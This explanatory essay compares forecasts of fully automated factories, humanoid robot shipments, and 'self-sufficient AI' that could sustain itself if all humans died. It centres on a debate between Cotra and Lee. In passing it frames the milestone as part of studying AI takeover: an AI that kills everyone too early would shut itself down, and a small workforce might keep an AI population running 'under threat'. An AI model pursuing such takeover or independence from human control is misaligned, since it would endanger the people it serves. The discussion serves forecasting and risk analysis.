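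Forecasters also differ in what they are predicting. Some predict a plant without floor workers, where machines do all the production but people elsewhere can still design, supply and repair the plant. Others predict an industry where most plants run this way, including old ones and those with short production runs. Still others predict a supply chain that could survive without any humans, which would require machines to do everything, including repairing the machines that do the repairs.

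### A car factory without assembly workers

The business research company Gartner (2025) predicts that at least one carmaker will have fully automated vehicle assembly by 2030. It reports that 12 of the world's top 25 carmakers are already piloting advanced robots in their factories. In the same press release, Gartner predicts that the industry's AI "euphoria" will end in disappointment, with only 5% of carmakers keeping up strong growth in AI investment by 2029. The two predictions could both be right, because the first requires only one carmaker to automate assembly fully.

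The forecast has become stronger as news sites have repeated it. Fabio Hölscher, an analyst at Warburg Research, considers it plausible that a fully robotic car factory will open in China by 2030, according to Mein-MMO's *Experts predict*. Vezess, a Hungarian motoring site, describes this as joint research that expects such a factory by 2030 at the latest. Carscoops writes of a factory "with no humans at all", but adds that American carmakers with fully automated lines would still have people in the rest of the plant. Gartner itself expects new jobs in robot maintenance and AI oversight. The forecast is therefore about the assembly line, and it leaves open whether a line would count as fully automated if a technician had to free a jammed part twice a shift.

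City News Service is less hopeful, estimating that humanoids won't take on wiring harnesses, welding, painting or polishing in car production until about 2034 at the earliest. Only the wiring matters much for full automation, since ordinary robots already do most of the welding and painting. If both estimates are right, the first fully automated line will need a specialised wiring machine or a car with redesigned wiring. Gartner's forecast requires only one company to do this for one model, which is possible for a company with a lot of money.

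### Samsung's hundred factories

Samsung plans to automate its factories worldwide fully or almost fully by 2030, according to Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper that cites Bloomberg. Humanoid robots would work on the assembly lines, and AI agents would replace shop-floor supervisors. The company's own announcement is vaguer, and a factory could fit its description with thousands of people still working there. Samsung (2026) promised to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with agents for quality control, production and logistics, and with robots introduced in stages.

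Samsung's timetable is tight for a company with more than 100 factories. It showed its board a prototype of its first humanoid only in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to debut its 1st humanoid robot at CES 2027* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Late to the race* quotes an analyst, Yang Seung-yoon, who expects testing on real production lines to begin in earnest in 2027.

Kris Hauser, who runs Samsung's robotics lab, says a 99% success rate may not be enough for a factory, which can require 99.99%, according to Playtech's *Samsung pregătește primul său robot umanoid*. Xiaomi's nut-loading robots cut their failure rate from 9.8% to 2% in four months. If they kept cutting it by the same factor every four months, they would reach the 0.01% failure rate that Hauser's higher figure implies in about 13 more months. This assumption is optimistic because the last errors are usually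 the rarest and the hardest to reproduce. The estimate also covers only one task at one station. On this basis, a few showcase lines look feasible by 2030, but a hundred factories look much less feasible.

On December 31, 2016, Fortune reported that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, was aiming to fully automate its Chinese factories. Ten years later, Vedomosti still lists Foxconn among the companies with projects for fully robotic plants, or at least much deeper automation. Many of these companies have set 2030 as the deadline for large-scale use.

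### Counting humanoids

An industry without floor workers would need many robots, and forecasters have recently been too cautious about how many will ship. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). In April, the market research firm IDC (2026) expected worldwide shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. By the autumn it expected more than 750,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

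City News Service puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 18,000 in 2025 and 62,500 in 2026. It describes these figures as domestic to China, but IDC counted about the same number worldwide in 2025, and Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics, which leaves out consumer and military models, counted only about 7,000 sold in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of the 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data. Carmakers typically had a handful or a few dozen per plant.

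Sources also disagree about how the robots are used. IDC found that 69% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. In another count, reported in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Part of the gap may come from how the sources classify uses, since a robot that greets visitors at a trade fair could count as either an exhibit or a commercial application.

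Even if all 62,500 went to work in factories, they would equal about a tenth of the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. Shipments also don't measure how many workers the robots replace. Robots that load parts at a quarter of a worker's speed replace relatively few.

### Machines that could outlast people

In January 2026, Cotra set the much harder target of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

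To keep AI systems running without people, robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centers. The systems could grow at first by making their own software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same hardware. Eventually they would need new hardware, so they would have to mine pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build more power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to replace materials that ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Under the removal test, the whole chain would have to reach adequacy and stay there.

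AI systems that were able to maintain the power stations but weren't yet doing so wouldn't meet the definition. If everyone died while people still did that work, the power might fail before the AI systems could build the robots they needed. Cotra thinks it is an advantage that the definition depends on actual use, because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate it quickly once they can. She is interested in the milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and a system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also shut itself down.

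Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, in a conversation with Cotra, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts a 10 to 20% chance on never. Lee bases this mainly on experience. About six years earlier, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, because they worked well and were useful. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects the causes were maintenance, reliability and thin profits rather than a missing invention.

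### Minds or bodies

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough, as was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful within months. Lee thinks the software might be ready within ten years but the bodies won't be. Like Rodney Brooks, he stresses the hand, which has to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, said some people reply to Brooks that a robot could make up for poor touch with sensors that people lack, just as self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

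Some failures clearly come from software. Vedomosti, citing Reuters, describes a robot that learned a job at one station but couldn't do it with the same body at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different. Training data are also scarce. City News Service estimates that a basic general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of recordings from real robots, while only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. Training on videos of people, as Figure does, may fill some of the gap.

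Remote control is a rough test of robot bodies, because the person steering the robot supplies the intelligence. If current bodies were good enough, companies could hire people in low-wage countries to steer them through ordinary factory jobs, but very few do. This favours Lee's view, though not decisively, because a remote operator feels little of what the robot touches and sees everything slightly late, and software running on the robot would avoid at least the delay. On the whole, Cotra's view fits sorting and loading well, while Lee's fits repairs that a worker does by feel.

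### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Lee contrasts this with a robot prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Production models are already much cheaper, and Koetsier reports that the average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But Vedomosti cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, and their motors, gears, joints and sensors wear out.

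Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. If production doubled every year from 62,500 humanoids in 2026, factories would make a million in 2030, close to the higher forecasts, and the total ever built would pass 100 million in 2036, around the end of Cotra's ten years. Lee considers 100 million to a billion robots the relevant scale, and expects reaching it to take 10 to 20 years from the first robot with all the necessary human abilities. He accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he objects that the total built includes robots that no longer work.

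Frequent breakdowns don't rule out self-sufficiency, because robots could repair one another. If a robot fails once a week and another needs an hour to fix it, repairs take up less than 1% of their time. Spare parts are the larger problem. A hundred million robots that each needed a new motor every week would use more than five billion motors a year, and the same robots would have to mine the metal and make the motors. Lee concedes that robots this fragile would be good enough if an AI population needed only a thousand bodies, since the AIs could constantly replace them.

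### What chip workers know

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from malfunctioning. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng goes further and calls this knowledge irreplaceable, one of several dependencies that even a superintelligent AI couldn't design around.

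"Irreplaceable" seems too strong, since chip makers replace experts whenever they retire. Cotra replies to Lee that companies will have trained AI systems on these jobs while the experts are still there, because doing so is profitable. Cotra also argues that future systems may be able to learn an unfamiliar job as a newcomer would, by reading the textbooks and improving by trial and error.

The first reply considerably weakens the thought experiment, because Lee's experts vanish overnight while Cotra expects years of overlap. The second reply depends on an ability that AI agents still lack. In January 2026, Cotra listed learning on the job and long-term memory among their weaknesses, and later that year, models that played a board game repeatedly barely improved. Trial and error may also be slow. If a wrong setting shows up only when the finished chip fails a test, even a clever learner has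 to wait weeks to discover the mistake.

Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss a general version of this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan has argued that systems such as self-driving cars have to meet failures in the real world before they can learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not volunteer to be the test subjects. In a chip factory, the second obstacle would be managers refusing to let an AI system practise on expensive wafers.

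### Mines, poles and crawl spaces

The difficult jobs in a chip factory are in one place, but much of the last 1% that Lee expects people to keep doing is scattered around the world, in mining, logging, climbing poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. Maintaining power lines poses the same problem. Collier worried that companies have a strong reason to automate chip making but much less reason to automate the thousands of small suppliers further up the supply chain.

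Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs at roughly the same time. She bases this on how mental work was automated. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one by one, with special methods, and language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. The comparison is reasonable, but language models could learn from an enormous amount of existing text, and nobody has a comparable record of physical work such as repairing pumps in Chilean mines.

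A self-sufficient AI population would also have fewer jobs to fill than today's economy, because it wouldn't need food, clothes or schools. *AI industrial takeoff* calculates how many fewer by using government input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace everything a product needs. Gold, for instance, would still be needed because electronics use it.

### How far profit pulls

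Lee doubts that removing people from a chip factory would be hugely profitable. The owner would save thousands of salaries, but the machines might not run any faster, and most of the routine tasks are probably automated already. The remaining workers are there largely to fix things. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outgrowing what TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. The world needs more factories, and people who can run them are hard to find outside Taiwan. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. He suspects the scarce input is expertise, which brings the discussion back to tacit knowledge.

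Cotra also expects little delay between AI being able to do the work and being used for it. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because people in the industry like new technology and regulators watch few of its products closely.

On this account, profit could well lead companies to remove most of their workers, but it gives them little reason to remove the last few, who cost little per machine. Lee therefore expects specialised machines and people to keep working together for a long time. For Cotra's forecast to come true, something else would have to lead companies to replace those last workers, most likely robots so general and cheap that companies use them for the odd jobs too.

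### Routes that skip robots

Cotra's forecast rests on tiny self-copying machines as well as humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems might develop these machines by directing laboratory research, with people and robots doing the experiments. She imagines something like bacteria, built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen and able to replicate within hours. AI systems running on such machines would not need robot hands or TSMC's chip factories.

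Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He compares it with flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Living cells may likewise have advantages that steel and plastic can't match, such as healing. Microscopic machines can copy themselves, as bacteria do, but no bacterium makes a computer. Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about how fast systems far more intelligent than people could discover new technology, and robot trials provide very little evidence about that. Someone could accept all of Lee's arguments about hands and motors and still make a forecast close to Cotra's.

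### People with earpieces

Cotra and Lee agree more about a weaker milestone, in which AI supplies the knowledge and people supply unskilled labour. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI system would tell them what to pick up and where to put it. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people because there are so many scattered jobs.

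The number of people needed to sustain an AI population affects the risk that worries Cotra. If it takes tens of millions, the AI population depends on the cooperation of a whole society, but if a thousand are enough, a small group could do it, willingly or under threat.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes an "industrial explosion" in which machines build more machines at an increasing rate. The first stage is the same arrangement, with AI directing human workers. Forethought estimates that better-guided workers could double physical output, better-run companies could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots take over the manual work and build more robots. The third stage uses microscopic machines.

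For the second stage, Forethought estimates how long the stock of robots and other equipment would take to double. One method starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate it would take about two years to reproduce itself, and Forethought expects AI management to shorten this to about a year. The other method starts from a hypothetical robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each, because it never stops and is unusually productive. It would earn back its price in five months. After allowing for the cost of new factories and for savings on human mental work, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year.

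Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If the number of robots took a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. The number of robots in the model would become infinite after six years, so physical limits would have to stop the process earlier.

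A humanoid robot that earns $100,000 by loading nuts can pay for another robot, but people still build it. Robots multiply by themselves only when they can do every job in the chain, which is the point Cotra and Lee dispute. If each robot does enough work in a year to build one more and then wears out, the population doesn't grow. *AI industrial takeoff* notes that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine something far more radical.

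### What would change their minds

Collier asked both what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how fast factories are making humanoids. She also wants to know whether somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall with production. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would forecast a later date for the robot route. Figure's trial in thirty unfamiliar homes suggests that robotics hasn't stagnated.

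Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if engineers fitted machines with bigger knobs. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, which should move him somewhat towards Cotra's view. But by IDC's count, most of those robots went to places where they don't replace workers, and shipment figures don't show how long a robot lasts.

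Cotra also wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain, recording which tasks people still do at TSMC, in power stations and in mines, and how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that the systems now depend on tens of millions of people. If that number doesn't shrink over the next few years, she will conclude that progress is slower than she expected. Lee would give less weight to a decline brought about by specialised machines. Xiaomi's phone line, which saves a lot of labour but still needs people, would count as progress on Cotra's map, but it is also what Lee expects to see if people remain necessary.
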